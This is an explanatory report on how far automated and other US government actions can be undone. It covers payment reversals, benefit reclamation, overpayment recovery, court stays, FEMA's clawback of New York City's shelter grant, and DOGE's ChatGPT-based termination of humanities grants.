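# Which automated government actions can be undone: payments, personnel, data and enforcement

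## What it means to undo a government action

Government offices make official decisions about people, such as granting or stopping a benefit, hiring or dismissing an employee, entering a fact in a file, issuing a fine, or ordering an arrest. Administrative law governs these decisions and lets people contest them, usually inside the agency first and then in court. Software now does much of the work behind these decisions. Some of it applies simple fixed rules, like a payment system that drops anyone whose file lacks a document. Some uses machine learning, in which a program infers its rules from past cases. Officials also use ordinary chatbots, as when US officials screened humanities grants with ChatGPT.

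An *automated government action* is an official act that software selects, decides or carries out, with or without a person approving each case. Undoing one that proves wrong can mean cancelling a document, restoring a person to her previous situation, or compensating her for something that cannot be returned. An agency may do one of these without doing the others.

### What the software does

Software can take part in a government action at three levels. It *flags* when it picks out cases for an official to decide. It *decides* when its output is itself the official act, but someone still has to carry it out. It *executes* when the same process also carries out the act, for example by stopping a payment, disabling a login or taking a fine from a bank account.

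Lawyers usually classify decisions by how much of the process is automated. Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (2026), which compares several countries' law, sorts them into human, hybrid and fully automated decisions. In a hybrid decision, such as one on a social benefit, an algorithm makes a proposal and an official has the final word. The paper's example of full automation is the speed camera, where a machine handles the whole penalty process. But how easily a decision can be undone depends at least as much on whether it has been carried out as on whether it was hybrid or fully automated. A driver who receives a fine in the post usually has time to object before she pays, while a benefit payment can stop without the recipient doing anything.

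Legislators have mostly focused on who decides. Since 2017, Germany has allowed fully automated decisions only where the authority has no discretion, and Italy's Law 132 of 2025 confines AI to a supporting role under a human decision-maker. Canada's rules are broader. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to technology that "either assists or replaces" an official's judgment, and the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes any system that "makes or supports" decisions. This breadth is sensible because an official who approves 10,000 flags in an eight-hour day has less than three seconds for each, so her approval adds little.

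According to Ferrari Zumbini, lawyers also still debate whether an automatic rejection is a final decision, which a person can appeal at once, or only a step towards a later human decision. In Austria the person concerned can halt the automated process before it ends and ask for a human assessment. Such a right requires an interval between the decision and its effect, and software that executes its own decisions can remove that interval.

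### Three stages, three kinds of undoing

A government action begins with a decision. It *takes effect* when it changes someone's money, job, records or liberty, which may happen in the same second or a year later. The consequences then spread. For example, a stopped payment can lead to a month of unpaid rent, which may lead to eviction.

What it takes to undo a wrong tax notice depends on what has happened since it was issued. De Bellis, in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, compared how eleven jurisdictions would treat a notice for extra tax and a fraud penalty that a data-mining program issued with no reason beyond its own result. In many of them a court or the tax authority would annul it, in some because the authority gave no reasons and in others because it lacked evidence. Annulment is a form of *rescission*, the cancelling of an act on paper. If the taxpayer has not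 yet paid, rescission is nearly all that is needed. If she has paid, she must also get the money back. This is *restoration*, which puts a person or thing back in the position it would have been in. If she sold her car to pay, the refund does not bring back the car. *Compensation* is payment for a loss like this when it is not restored. Two specific forms of restoration are *reinstatement*, which returns a dismissed person to the job, and *clawback*, which takes back money that the government has already paid out.

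The law of reparation between states makes the same distinctions. The International Law Commission (2001), the United Nations body that drafts such rules, wrote in its commentary on state responsibility that a state must restore the situation that existed before its wrongful act and pay for any damage that remains. Restoring it can require a legal step, such as rescinding an unlawful administrative measure, or a physical one, such as releasing a prisoner. Some cases need both. In 1933 an international court held that Czechoslovakia had to return a Budapest university's real estate in its earlier condition and free of the official measures that encumbered it. Cancelling the measures alone would not have returned the property. These rules govern dealings between states, and a benefit claimant cannot sue under them, but they are a good source of precise distinctions.

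Restoration has a narrow and a wide meaning. In the narrow sense, it brings back the situation before the wrongful act, while in the wide sense it creates the situation that would exist now if the act had never happened. The International Law Commission chose the narrow meaning because the wide one requires someone to work out what would have happened, and it left the remaining losses to compensation. For the person affected, the wide meaning usually matters more. A clerk who gets her old desk and salary back after two years is restored in the narrow sense, but she still lacks the two raises and the pension credits she would have had.

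When an agency's fault is procedural, such as cancelling a benefit without the notice that the law requires, the remedy may be a new decision with proper notice, and that decision may come out the same way. The commentary gives a similar example, a 2001 ruling against the United States for failing to inform foreign detainees of their consular rights. The remedy there was reconsideration of the conviction, not automatic release.

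### Grades of reversibility

An action is *reversible* if the situation before it can be restored quickly and at low cost. It is *reversible at a cost* if restoration can only be slow, expensive or partial. It is *irreversible* if restoration is impossible at any price and only compensation remains.

The last two grades need a clear boundary, because an agency has an interest in calling a reversal impossible when it is only tedious. The International Law Commission considers restitution "materially impossible" when, for example, the property no longer exists or has decayed until it is worthless. Legal, practical, political and administrative obstacles do not make it impossible. By that standard, reopening a closed account is still possible even if an agency's payment system has no function for it. The Commission does excuse a state from restitution where the burden would be out of all proportion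 to the benefit, and lets it pay compensation instead. Restitution in such cases is still possible. The Commission also allows for partial impossibility, so one action can fall into several grades at once. For example, an agency can correct a payroll entry in an hour and still have no way to return the apartment that the employee lost because of the error.

Two governments, including Canada's, already use reversibility to sort automated systems. In the 2024 wording of Canada's directive on automated decision-making, impacts range from "reversible and brief" at Level I to "irreversible and perpetual" at Level IV, and a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed including reversibility in the definition of each level, using the categories easily reversible, likely reversible,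 difficult to reverse and irreversible.

Departments determine a system's level by filling in a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its May 2026 version has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, and the share of points earned sets the level. Reversibility is covered by the questions on impact, along with rights, health, economic interests and more, and these carry at most 52 points, or 31%. A system that earned every impact point and none elsewhere would land in Level II, which runs from 26% to 50%, and Level II systems may decide without direct human involvement. In practice, a system with grave effects would also earn points elsewhere, for its data or the kind of decision it makes, but low scores on unrelated questions can still dilute the effect of irreversibility on its level.

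Article 7 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to weigh how easily an outcome can be corrected or reversed before it adds a new use to the law's list of high-risk AI. The Commission may not treat any outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. This caution is understandable, but it puts a benefit that stopped for one afternoon in the same class as a deportation whenever both harm a fundamental right.

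### Five tests

Five questions settle which grade fits a case.

Whether an action can be undone depends partly on whether what was taken can still be returned. Money is easy to return because any dollar can replace the missing one. A demolished house cannot be returned, and neither can a night spent in a cell. When a factory at Chorzów, Poland, could not be returned to its owners, an international court ruled in 1928 that its value should be paid instead.

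A government action is harder to undo once the record or property involved has passed to someone else. An agency controls only its own files, so once it has sent a record to other offices, as when the US tax agency matched its records against an immigration enforcement list, correcting the original leaves the copies unchanged. In a 1933 arbitration over forests in Central Rhodope, the claim for the forests' return failed partly because third parties had acquired rights in them since the taking. The International Law Commission thought that much depends on whether such third parties acted in good faith and without notice of the claim.

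Restoring what a government took can become harder with time. The Rhodope forests had changed since they were taken, and only detailed inquiries could have established their condition. Jobs and benefits also become harder to restore when the agency fills the post, the claimant moves, or the official who knew the case retires.

Undoing a government action requires someone with the legal power, staff and willingness to restore what the action changed. Sometimes that person works for another government or a private bank and has no duty to the agency that made the mistake.

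If an agency can find every affected case with one query and fix them all with one command, it can correct 10,000 errors with little more work than ten. Otherwise, the work grows with the number of cases.

An action that fails the existence test cannot be undone, at least for the thing that is gone. Failing one of the other tests more often makes the action harder to undo, though it can also become impossible if there are too many copies, too much time has passed or someone flatly refuses to cooperate.

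### How a court pauses an action

An action may take effect while it is still under review. Some laws prevent this through a rule of *suspensive effect*, under which filing a challenge pauses the action until someone decides the challenge. A *delay requirement* is a broader term for any rule that an action may not take effect until a set time has passed or someone has completed a specified check. Until 1996, US deportation law automatically paused removal for most people who challenged it. Congress then reversed the default, so removal now goes ahead unless a court orders otherwise.

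If the law does not automatically pause an action, the person affected must ask a judge to pause it. An *injunction* orders someone, here the agency, to do or not do something. A *stay* suspends the decision itself, so the agency temporarily has no authority to act on it. The US Supreme Court explained the difference in Nken v. Holder (2009). Jean Marc Nken, a Cameroonian who said he feared persecution for protesting against his government, asked for a stay of removal while a court reviewed his case. The US government argued that he first had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the law prohibited his removal. The Court disagreed, because judges would then have to decide the case to gain the time to decide it. It applied the traditional test, in which a judge considers whether the applicant has made a strong showing that he is likely to win, whether he will suffer irreparable injury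 without the stay, whether the stay would substantially injure others, and where the public interest lies. The first two factors matter most.

*Irreparable harm* is the legal test of whether a later judgment could make good the loss. An applicant for a stay must show more than a possibility of such harm, and even then is not entitled to one. The test resembles irreversibility, but a judge applies it in advance, for one applicant, and has to rely on what the parties say about how repair works. In *Nken v. Holder*, the Court held that removal alone is not irreparable harm, reasoning that a person who wins after removal can get effective relief because the government helps them return and restores their former immigration status. The Court relied partly on the government's account of that process. According to the encyclopedia article *Nken v. Holder*, which draws on Lyle Denniston's reporting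 for SCOTUSblog, the government wrote to the Court in 2012 to admit that its briefing had overstated how reliably it brought wrongly removed people back.

### One fault, many errors

A *batch action* is one run of a system that acts on many people or records at once, so one fault repeats across all of them. An official who misreads a regulation harms the people on her own caseload until a colleague notices, while a program with the same misreading applies it in one night to everyone whose file fits. Ferrari Zumbini traces this to a shift in when officials exercise judgment. They used to weigh each case at the end, but now designers fix the criteria and weights once, before any case arrives. De Bellis gives an example from New York, where an algorithm reassessed property values but none of the owners whose property had lost value got lower taxes. A state court found this arbitrary.

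Whether one correction can repair a whole batch of decisions depends on the kind of fault. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), the product of a workshop on contesting government AI, distinguishes several. If a program misstates the law, the agency can fix the rule and rerun the batch. If it learned from biased or irrelevant data, it has to be retrained first. If the data about one person are wrong, somebody has to look at that person's case. An official may also misunderstand an unclear recommendation. A probabilistic tool produces some errors even when nobody makes a mistake, so there is no defect to fix and nothing to distinguish the wrong cases from the right ones. Rerunning a batch also requires good records. *Challenging the Machine* recommends that a system be able to reproduce any past decision from the same inputs, which requires the agency to keep every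 version of the software and its settings.

Most legal remedies, by contrast, correct one case at a time. In France, Germany and the Netherlands, taxpayers must object to the tax authority before going to court, and De Bellis notes that legal scholars value the Dutch objection phase as a way to catch errors early in automated decision-making. But an objection corrects only the objector's case. People on low incomes find objecting hardest, and free legal help is scarce. Unless someone at the agency compares the objections and sees the pattern, the error remains in the cases of everyone who didn't object. Pauses can also be limited to individual cases. The immigration statute in Nken lets courts other than the Supreme Court block the operation of the removal provisions only for an individual.

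### A stop-payment run, corrected at three dates

In a hypothetical example, an agency pays a monthly benefit of $900. One morning its software stops payment on 10,000 accounts that it has classed as ineligible. It is wrong about 3% of them, so 300 people lose money they are entitled to. The agency pays simple interest of 5% a year on arrears. Each month, it loses touch with 1% of those among the 300 it can still reach, because they move or die.

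| Date of correction | Arrears per person | Arrears, all 300 | Interest per person | People out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | $0 | $0 | $0 | 0 |
| After two months | $1,800 | $540,000 | $3.75 | 6 |
| After two years | $21,600 | $6,480,000 | $1,035 | 64 |

If the next payment is a week away, the agency can cancel the stops on the same day, before they affect anyone's payment. Rescission then undoes nearly everything. The exceptions are things the agency has already sent out, which might include 300 alarming letters or a copy of the stop list that went to another office that afternoon.

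Correcting the run that quickly requires knowing which 300 accounts are wrong. If one faulty rule produced all the errors, a query finds them in minutes. If a statistical model made scattered errors, staff must read all 10,000 files. At half an hour each, that takes 5,000 hours, or about seven weeks for twenty reviewers working 35 hours a week. The agency could restart every payment during the review. The 300 would then receive the $270,000 a month they are owed, but the agency would also send $8.73 million a month to 9,700 people who are not entitled to it. It would then try to recover some of that money. Few agencies would choose this, so a fault that staff notice on the first day can easily take two months to correct.

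After two months the agency owes each person two payments and $3.75 in interest. The agency can easily pay the interest, but it would not cover one late fee on the rent. Some of the 300 people have borrowed at high rates, skipped medicine or received an eviction notice, and the agency's records don't include any of this. These losses can be partly repaired through claims that each person must make and prove, if the law allows such claims.

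After two years the arrears come to $6.48 million, and the agency cannot deliver about $1.4 million of it because it no longer knows where 64 of the people are. The amount owed to the rest is open to dispute. Entitlement depends on income and household, both of which have changed, so a caseworker has to reconstruct what each person would have received each month. Staff may have replaced the software since, and nobody can rerun the batch without the old version. Back pay does not restore the tenancies of people who lost a home in the first winter. When a claimant has died, the money goes to the heirs, if the agency can find them.

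## Money paid out by mistake

A mistaken payment ought to be among the easiest agency errors to undo. The agency is most likely to recover the money in the first few days, when it may still be able to reverse the payment through the banks without asking the recipient. After that, it is an ordinary creditor, and recovery depends on whether it can find the recipient and whether the recipient can repay.

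### Recall on each payment system

A paper check moves no money until someone deposits it and a bank presents it for payment. Until then the agency can ask the Treasury to stop it, so wrong checks still in the mail do little damage. Once someone deposits a check, the Federal Reserve Banks usually handle it under Regulation J, the Federal Reserve's rules for checks and transfers, as far as the Treasury's own rules for government checks allow. Under the regulation's part on checks, *Collection of Checks and Other Items by Federal Reserve Banks* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a bank that sends in a check guarantees that it is entitled to the payment and that nobody has altered the check. If a thief has changed the amount, the loss can therefore pass back from bank to bank. If the right person cashes an unaltered check for a benefit she was not entitled to, the bank has not broken its guarantee,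 and the agency has to collect from her. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop issuing most paper checks by the end of that September, so fewer payments will have this delay in which to catch mistakes.

Most federal benefits and salaries are paid through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), a network banks use to exchange payments in bulk. An agency sends a file containing batches of one or more payments, and the network passes each payment to the recipient's bank. The Federal Reserve settles these files on a pre-arranged schedule rather than immediately, according to *NOTC Legal Memo No 1* (2025), published by the finance newsletter Notes on the Crises.

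The sender can also take back an ACH payment after settlement with a *reversal*, a second entry for the same amount in the opposite direction. According to *Reversals and Enforcement*, a guide from Nacha, which writes the network's rules, a reversal must reach the recipient's bank within five banking days of the settlement date. It is allowed only if the original payment was a duplicate, went to the wrong recipient, had the wrong amount or in some cases the wrong date, or was a certain kind of pay deposit to a departing employee. The recipient's bank may return a reversal sent for any other reason, by the second banking day for an organization's account or within about sixty days for a consumer's account if the consumer signs a statement.

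Federal agencies use this network under a Treasury regulation, *Federal Government Participation in the Automated Clearing House*. Anyone who authorizes federal direct deposit agrees that the government may reverse a duplicate or erroneous payment. To reverse one, the agency must meet Nacha's time limit and certify to the Treasury that the reversal complies with the law on recovering that payment. Nacha can fine private senders up to $500,000 and suspend them from the network for the worst abuses, but the regulation does not apply Nacha's enforcement rules to agencies.

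The government can also reverse an entire erroneous file, so an agency that accidentally sends 10,000 payments twice can correct them with one instruction if it notices within the week. Mistakes about eligibility are harder to reverse, because a payment that reached the intended person in the intended amount on the intended day fits none of Nacha's permitted reasons, even if the recipient was not entitled to it. The Treasury regulation refers more broadly to "erroneous" entries, but it uses Nacha's definitions for terms it does not define, so the same restriction seems to apply. Even without that restriction, an agency would often miss the five-day deadline, since staff in the stop-payment example need seven weeks to read 10,000 files.

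After the window closes, the sender can only ask the recipient's bank to return the payment. Under a rule in Nacha's *ACH Operations Bulletin #1-2024* (2024), the bank may refuse. Since April 2025, it must respond within ten banking days. Banks might not have to respond to federal agencies, however, because the Treasury regulation still adopts the 2021 edition of Nacha's rules.

Two other systems, both run by the Federal Reserve, settle each payment individually within seconds. Fedwire carries large and urgent transfers, and FedNow carries instant payments at any hour. Regulation J governs both, including when a federal agency is the sender. Under its FedNow part, *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service* in the Code of Federal Regulations, payment to the recipient's bank is complete when the Reserve Bank credits that bank's account or sends it the payment order, whichever comes first.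 Fedwire has a similar rule. On FedNow, the recipient's bank must credit the recipient immediately after accepting the order.

A sender that makes a mistake on either system cannot itself debit the recipient's account. Both parts of Regulation J incorporate Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, the standard US law on bank transfers. Under Article 4A, once the recipient's bank accepts an order, the sender can generally cancel it only if that bank agrees and the order was unauthorized or a mistake, such as a duplicate, a payment to the wrong recipient or an overpayment. The sender can still sue the recipient to get the money back.

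| System | When the payment settles | What the agency can do alone | What remains after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper check | After someone deposits it | Stop it before a bank presents it | Bank guarantees against theft and alteration, or collection from the recipient |
| ACH | On a set schedule | Reverse it within five banking days, for listed errors | A request that the recipient's bank may refuse, or collection |
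| Fedwire | Within seconds, during operating hours | Nothing | A request that the recipient's bank may refuse, or collection |
| FedNow | Within seconds, at any hour | Nothing | A request that the recipient's bank may refuse, or collection |

### What instant payment would change

If agencies moved benefits from ACH to FedNow, they would lose the five-day window for reversing payments. The loss would matter most for mechanical faults. The agency that paid 10,000 people twice would have to send a request to every recipient's bank instead of reversing one file, and many recipients would have spent the money before their bank replied. The loss would matter less for eligibility errors, which reversals hardly cover today. Fraud falls between the two. A payment to a thief's account arguably went to the wrong recipient and so could be reversed, but a reversal recovers nothing once the thief has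 emptied the account, and instant payment lets him do that sooner.

FedNow leaves one chance to stop a mistaken payment. If the recipient's bank has reasonable cause to believe that its customer is not entitled to the money, it may delay accepting the payment order by telling the Reserve Bank that it needs more time. The bank may know that a three-day-old account has just received benefits in six different names, but it doesn't know whether a genuine customer's income is too high for the benefit, and the regulation doesn't require it to find out.

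The agency cannot easily build a pause into FedNow either, because a sender needs the Reserve Bank's written agreement to schedule a payment for a later business day. Any waiting period therefore has to run in the agency's own software before it sends the payment. A check that finishes the morning after the payment is sent is too late to stop it.

Fast payment also helps people whom an agency has wrongly left unpaid. An agency that finds it stopped benefits for 300 people by mistake could pay the arrears the same evening, even on a Sunday. The sender also cannot reverse a FedNow payment, which better protects recipients from an agency that wants to take back money it properly paid.

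### Benefits paid after death

When someone who receives Social Security, a veterans' pension or another federal benefit dies, payments often continue until the agency learns of the death. A Treasury regulation allows the agency to recover these payments from the bank that received them, instead of from the person who has the money. This procedure, called *reclamation*, covers direct deposits made after a recipient dies or becomes legally incapacitated, and those made after the death of someone for whom another person received the money.

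The agency starts a reclamation by sending the bank a notice that lists the payments. It must do so within 120 days of when it learned of the death, or would have learned of it by following reasonable business practices. If the agency stopped the regular payments and did not restart them before beginning the reclamation, the regulation presumes that it knew of the death by the time it stopped them. It therefore can't wait a year after stopping a benefit to send the notice.

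The notice can cover payments from the previous six years. But if the account balance exceeds the total of the post-death payments from those years, the bank owes all post-death payments, including older ones, up to the balance.

A bank owes everything it received after the death, but it can limit that amount if it did not know of the death. To do so, it must certify that it did not know, give the date it found out, and supply the names and last known addresses of the account's co-owners and of anyone who withdrew money after the death. It then returns whatever is left in the account, up to the total owed. The agency tries to collect the rest from the people who took it. If the agency fails, the bank must also pay the smaller of the remaining debt and the benefits it received in the first 45 days after the death. If a bank does not pay on time, the government takes the money from the account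 the bank uses at the Federal Reserve.

Suppose a woman with a $900 monthly benefit dies on March 10. The agency pays on the first of each month and makes fourteen more payments, or $12,600, before it learns of her death. Her daughter has withdrawn all but $2,000, and the bank didn't know of the death. The bank returns the $2,000 and gives the agency the daughter's name. If the agency collects nothing from her, the bank owes another $900, because only the April payment fell within 45 days of the death. The government then recovers $2,900, or 23% of what it overpaid. If the bank had known of the death from the start, it would have owed the full $12,600.

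The procedure works as well as it does because a bank is easy to find, has money and holds an account that the government can debit. Banks agree to these terms by accepting federal benefit payments. A bank can then recover the money from the customer's account if state law or its contract with her allows it, because the regulation neither grants nor removes that right.

An agency can also reclaim money by mistake, for instance after matching a death record to the wrong person. A bank that learns its customer is alive must tell the agency, which is supposed to resolve the dispute "in a timely manner", though the regulation sets no number of days. If the agency accepts the correction, it returns the money to the bank, and the customer then depends on the bank to restore her balance.

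### How much the government gets back

When neither reclamation nor the five-day window applies, the government has to identify the payment, find the recipient and collect the money. The best evidence on how well this works comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

GAO's *Payment Integrity* (2026) reported that 15 agencies estimated about $186 billion in improper payments across 64 programs for fiscal year 2025. An improper payment is one that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount. Overpayments accounted for about $153 billion, or 82%. The total was $24 billion higher than the year before. It omits some programs that agencies consider at high risk, including Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, the main cash welfare program. Inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, had called the previous year's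 estimates at seven agencies unreliable.

The $153 billion is an estimate of how much was paid in error, and it is a poor guide to how much an agency could recover. Agencies typically produce such estimates by checking a sample of payments and applying its error rate to the whole program. An auditor who finds errors in 40 of 400 sampled payments can estimate that about 100,000 of a program's million payments are wrong, but can identify only the 40 in the sample. The agency would have to find the rest one by one to recover them.

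GAO has published two sets of recovery figures for unemployment insurance during the COVID-19 pandemic. The states run this program with the US Department of Labor, and Congress added temporary programs to it in 2020. *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) covers overpayments that states found from March 2020 through March 2023, and *COVID-19 Relief* (2024) covers March 2020 through September 2023.

| Count | Overpayments | Recovered | Share recovered |
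|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance, as of May 2023 | $55.8 billion identified | $6.8 billion | 12.2% |
| Fraud only, as of May 2023 | $5.3 billion identified | $1.2 billion | 22.6% |
| The same recovered fraud, against all estimated fraud | $100 to $135 billion estimated | $1.2 billion | 0.9% to 1.2% |
| Pandemic-related programs, as of April 2024 | $55.2 billion identified | $3.7 billion | 6.7% |

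The two totals, $55.8 billion and $55.2 billion, cover different sets of programs. The later count is limited to the pandemic-related programs, while the earlier one appears to include regular unemployment insurance. That would explain how the recovered amount could be $3.1 billion lower a year later. States probably recover a larger share of overpayments from the regular program, because people return to it when they lose another job and the state can then deduct the old debt from the new benefit. A closed temporary program has no future benefits to deduct from.

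The states recovered about 23% of the fraud they identified, against about 11% of other overpayments, probably because the fraud that is easiest to identify is also easier to recover. A claimant who files under her own name and hides a part-time job is easy to find and bill, while a gang using stolen identities may never be counted. The states identified only about 4% to 5% of the fraud GAO estimates took place. The Department of Labor considers that estimate too high, but even if the true figure were half as large, the states would have recovered less than 3% of the fraud.

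A recovery rate can also be low because a state chose not to collect. States may waive (give up the right to collect) only overpayments that did not involve fraud. The Department of Labor subtracts waived amounts before it calculates its recovery rate, and GAO objects that this makes the rate look better. If a state identifies $100 million in overpayments, waives $40 million and collects $12 million, it has recovered 12% of its overpayments, but the department's method gives 20%. Both figures are useful, since the first measures how much money came back and the second measures how well the state collected what it tried to collect. The department at first rejected GAO's advice to publish the rate that includes waived amounts, then accepted it in May 2025, but had not published that rate as of February 2026.

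No comparable rate exists for the government's pandemic aid to small businesses. The Small Business Administration provided more than $1 trillion in loans and grants. In fiscal year 2023, it estimated that 40.5% of the payments it made to forgive Paycheck Protection Program loans were improper. GAO found that the agency had no adequate process for tracking the overpayments it identified or the money it recovered.

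### Whether grant money is lost once paid

The government won in the Supreme Court in *Department of Education v. California* (2025) partly because it was unlikely to recover the grant money once it was paid. In February 2025 the Department of Education began canceling teacher-training grants, leaving only 5 of 109 in place. The termination letters differed only in details such as names, grant numbers and dates. Eight states sued, and on March 10 a federal judge in Massachusetts ordered the department to restore their institutions' grants and keep paying while he considered the case. On April 4, three days before that order was due to expire, the Supreme Court suspended it by five votes to four.

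The majority's main reason was that the states had probably sued in the wrong court, because claims to enforce a contract with the government belong in the Court of Federal Claims. On the question of harm, it noted that the government had said it was unlikely to recover grant money once it was paid out, and that the states had not refuted this. No grantee had promised to return the money if the government won, and the judge had not required a bond. It reasoned that the states could keep their programs running with their own funds and sue for the money later.

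Justice Elena Kagan dissented. She pointed out that the government had not defended the legality of the cancellations, and that the states had consistently described programs they had already had to cut after losing the grants. She also thought the majority's reasoning about which court should hear the case was "at the least under-developed, and very possibly wrong". The precedent it relied on did not involve the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which the states had sued. In her view, the Court was more likely to make mistakes when it decided quickly, with thin briefing and no oral argument, and nothing in this case required it to do so.

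Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, disputed the claim about recovery, quoting a legal handbook on federal grants: "In the end, the Government usually gets its money." About $65 million in grant money remained, and there was no evidence that grantees had rushed to withdraw it in the 25 days since the judge's order. They generally requested money for expenses they had already incurred, the department could monitor the withdrawals, and some grantees faced annual audits. Several laws also allow the government to recoup grant money.

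On the evidence, Jackson's argument is stronger. The recipients were public universities, school systems and similar institutions that the department knew by name and that would still exist in ten years. Many would also apply for federal money again. The 6.7% recovery rate in pandemic unemployment programs therefore doesn't indicate how much these institutions would repay. The majority accepted the government's claim largely because the other side had not disproved it, although the party asking for a stay normally has to show the harm.

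The government had a better argument available. A grantee that drew money under a court order, for salaries it had actually paid, could later argue that it was entitled to all of it. The government might then fail to recover the money even from a solvent university, because it could not prove a debt. The majority mentioned only the lack of promises to repay and the lack of a bond.

The claim that the government is "unlikely to recover" overpayments is true of some recipients and false of others. A state has assets, a permanent address and future federal payments from which the government can deduct the debt. A poor household is often just as easy to find but has spent the money on rent and food. An agency can still collect by taking a little from each later benefit, but this is slow and can leave the family with less than it needs, which is partly why waivers exist. When a fraudster has used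 a stolen identity, the agency has only the name of someone who never received the money. In this report's terms, the overpayment to the state is reversible, the household's is reversible at a cost, and the fraudster's is usually irreversible in practice, although the money still exists.

### FEMA's reversal of a payment to New York City

The government took back a grant in full seven weeks before the Supreme Court accepted that paid-out grants were hard to recover. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ran the Shelter and Services Program, which reimbursed cities and charities for housing migrants whom the Department of Homeland Security had released from custody. According to the City of New York's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), FEMA reviewed and approved the city's expenses and paid it $80,481,861.42 on February 4, 2025. On February 11, the government withdrew the same amount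 from the city's main bank account through an ACH reversal, without notice.

People decided to recoup the money, and the payment network carried out the decision. Mary Comans, a senior FEMA official, declared that she spent all of February 10 recouping it, after Elon Musk and FEMA's acting head attacked the payments online. FEMA dismissed her the next day. Recouping the money was technically simple. Emily Brock of the Government Finance Officers Association explained, in an interview that Smart Cities Dive reported, that local governments enter their bank account numbers in federal grant portals when they apply.

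The reversal arrived on the fifth banking day after the payment, the last day the rules allow. The city accepts that it was in time but argues that the reason was not permitted, because the payment was not a duplicate and went to the right recipient in the right amount. FEMA's acting head told a federal court in Rhode Island of a concern that program money might be going to entities involved in illegal activity, and cited media reports of a gang operating in one of the city's shelter hotels. In its motion to dismiss the city's suit, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) described the episode as a withholding of reimbursement funds. Nacha's list of permitted reasons includes nothing like a suspicion about how a recipient's contractors behave, so the city's reading of the reversal rule looks right, though no court has yet ruled on it.

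The city sued on February 21 and asked for an emergency order to return the money. Judge Jennifer Rearden refused on March 5. *NYC takes a loss in fight against federal clawback* (Courthouse News, 2025) reported that she found the city had not made a strong case for irreparable harm. The funds were still "obligated", meaning the government had legally committed them to the city's grants and could still pay them. The city replied in later filings that a federal spending database had shown its grants at zero since February 12. FEMA announced the end of the whole program in April.

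As of July 8, 2026, the case was still awaiting its first major ruling, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *The City of New York v. Trump*. The government had moved to dismiss the suit in July 2025, and both sides had finished their arguments on that motion by September. By July 2026, the city had spent almost seventeen months trying to undo FEMA's reversal of the payment, which had taken the agency seven days.

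Chicago, Denver and Pima County, Arizona, also sued over the freezing and ending of the same program, and Kennelly (2025), the judge in Chicago, addressed their suit in *Memorandum Opinion and Order*. New York's lawyers have since sent Rearden a preliminary injunction from that case and a May 2026 ruling from Washington State's suit against the Department of Homeland Security.

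## Money withheld, cut off or wrongly collected

An agency that wrongly withholds or collects money can usually pay or refund it later. For this reason, US judges generally do not treat the loss of money alone as irreparable harm. The Supreme Court's majority relied on the possibility of later payment in *Department of Education v. California*.

Later repayment undoes most of the harm to a recipient with savings or cheap credit. A university that waits two years for $100,000 loses about $10,000 at 5% simple interest, and adding interest to the repayment would cover most of that loss. A recipient without reserves has to give up whatever the money was paying for, such as a research assistant, and may not get it back when the repayment comes.

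### How DOGE staff chose the humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US agency that funds books, archives, exhibitions and teacher training. Outside experts, staff and an advisory council review most proposals before the agency's head decides. In early April 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office President Trump had created that January, ended more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million. Scholars and their associations sued. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, McMahon, the New York judge who heard the case, used emails, spreadsheets and testimony to reconstruct how the grants were ended.

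NEH staff had already rated grants awarded under President Biden by how closely they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and a few other subjects. Justin Fox, a DOGE employee with no grants experience, then looked for reasons to end the grants that staff had rated "not applicable." He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description, asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told it to answer yes or no with an explanation of under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

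ChatGPT answered yes for a project to recover ancient Jewish writings and for a history of how plastics companies influenced city building codes. Ables and Kingsberry's *The DOGE-ing of the Humanities Is Being Reversed* reports that DOGE also cited DEI as a reason for canceling a museum's whaling-history project.

Michael McDonald, then NEH's acting chairman, asked Fox to spare the grants whose stated rationale showed no DEI component, but said the decision was DOGE's. He did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. Fox and Cavanaugh refused, and only about 40 Biden-era grants survived. On April 3, Fox reported that 1,208 of 1,220 notices to organizations had gone out that night. The terminations were effective from the day before, so most recipients could not have objected before they took effect. DOGE staff typed McDonald's signature on the notices, and one version cited "exceptional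 circumstances" as the reason for skipping the usual notification process.

A better prompt would not have saved many of these grants. DOGE also ended grants that it had not marked as DEI, because the previous administration had awarded them. The terminations were easier to reverse because the fault was in the rule DOGE applied to the whole batch. McMahon could rule for all the recipients together, without deciding whether any single project had been classified correctly.

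### One ruling, more than 1,400 restarts

On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She ordered the government to rescind the notices, treat them as having no legal effect and inform every affected recipient. She also barred it from using the terminations as grounds for spending the money elsewhere. She wrote that the injunction did not require immediate payment by NEH and did not decide whether any recipient had a contractual right to money.

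In July 2025 McMahon had temporarily suspended the terminations and barred NEH from committing the funds to anything else while the case continued. Her order did not restart the projects, and in May 2026 she found that the terminations were still in effect. NEH had meanwhile redirected some of its funding to a planned National Garden of American Heroes, and Ables and Kingsberry could not establish how much of the money meant for the canceled grants had gone to other uses.

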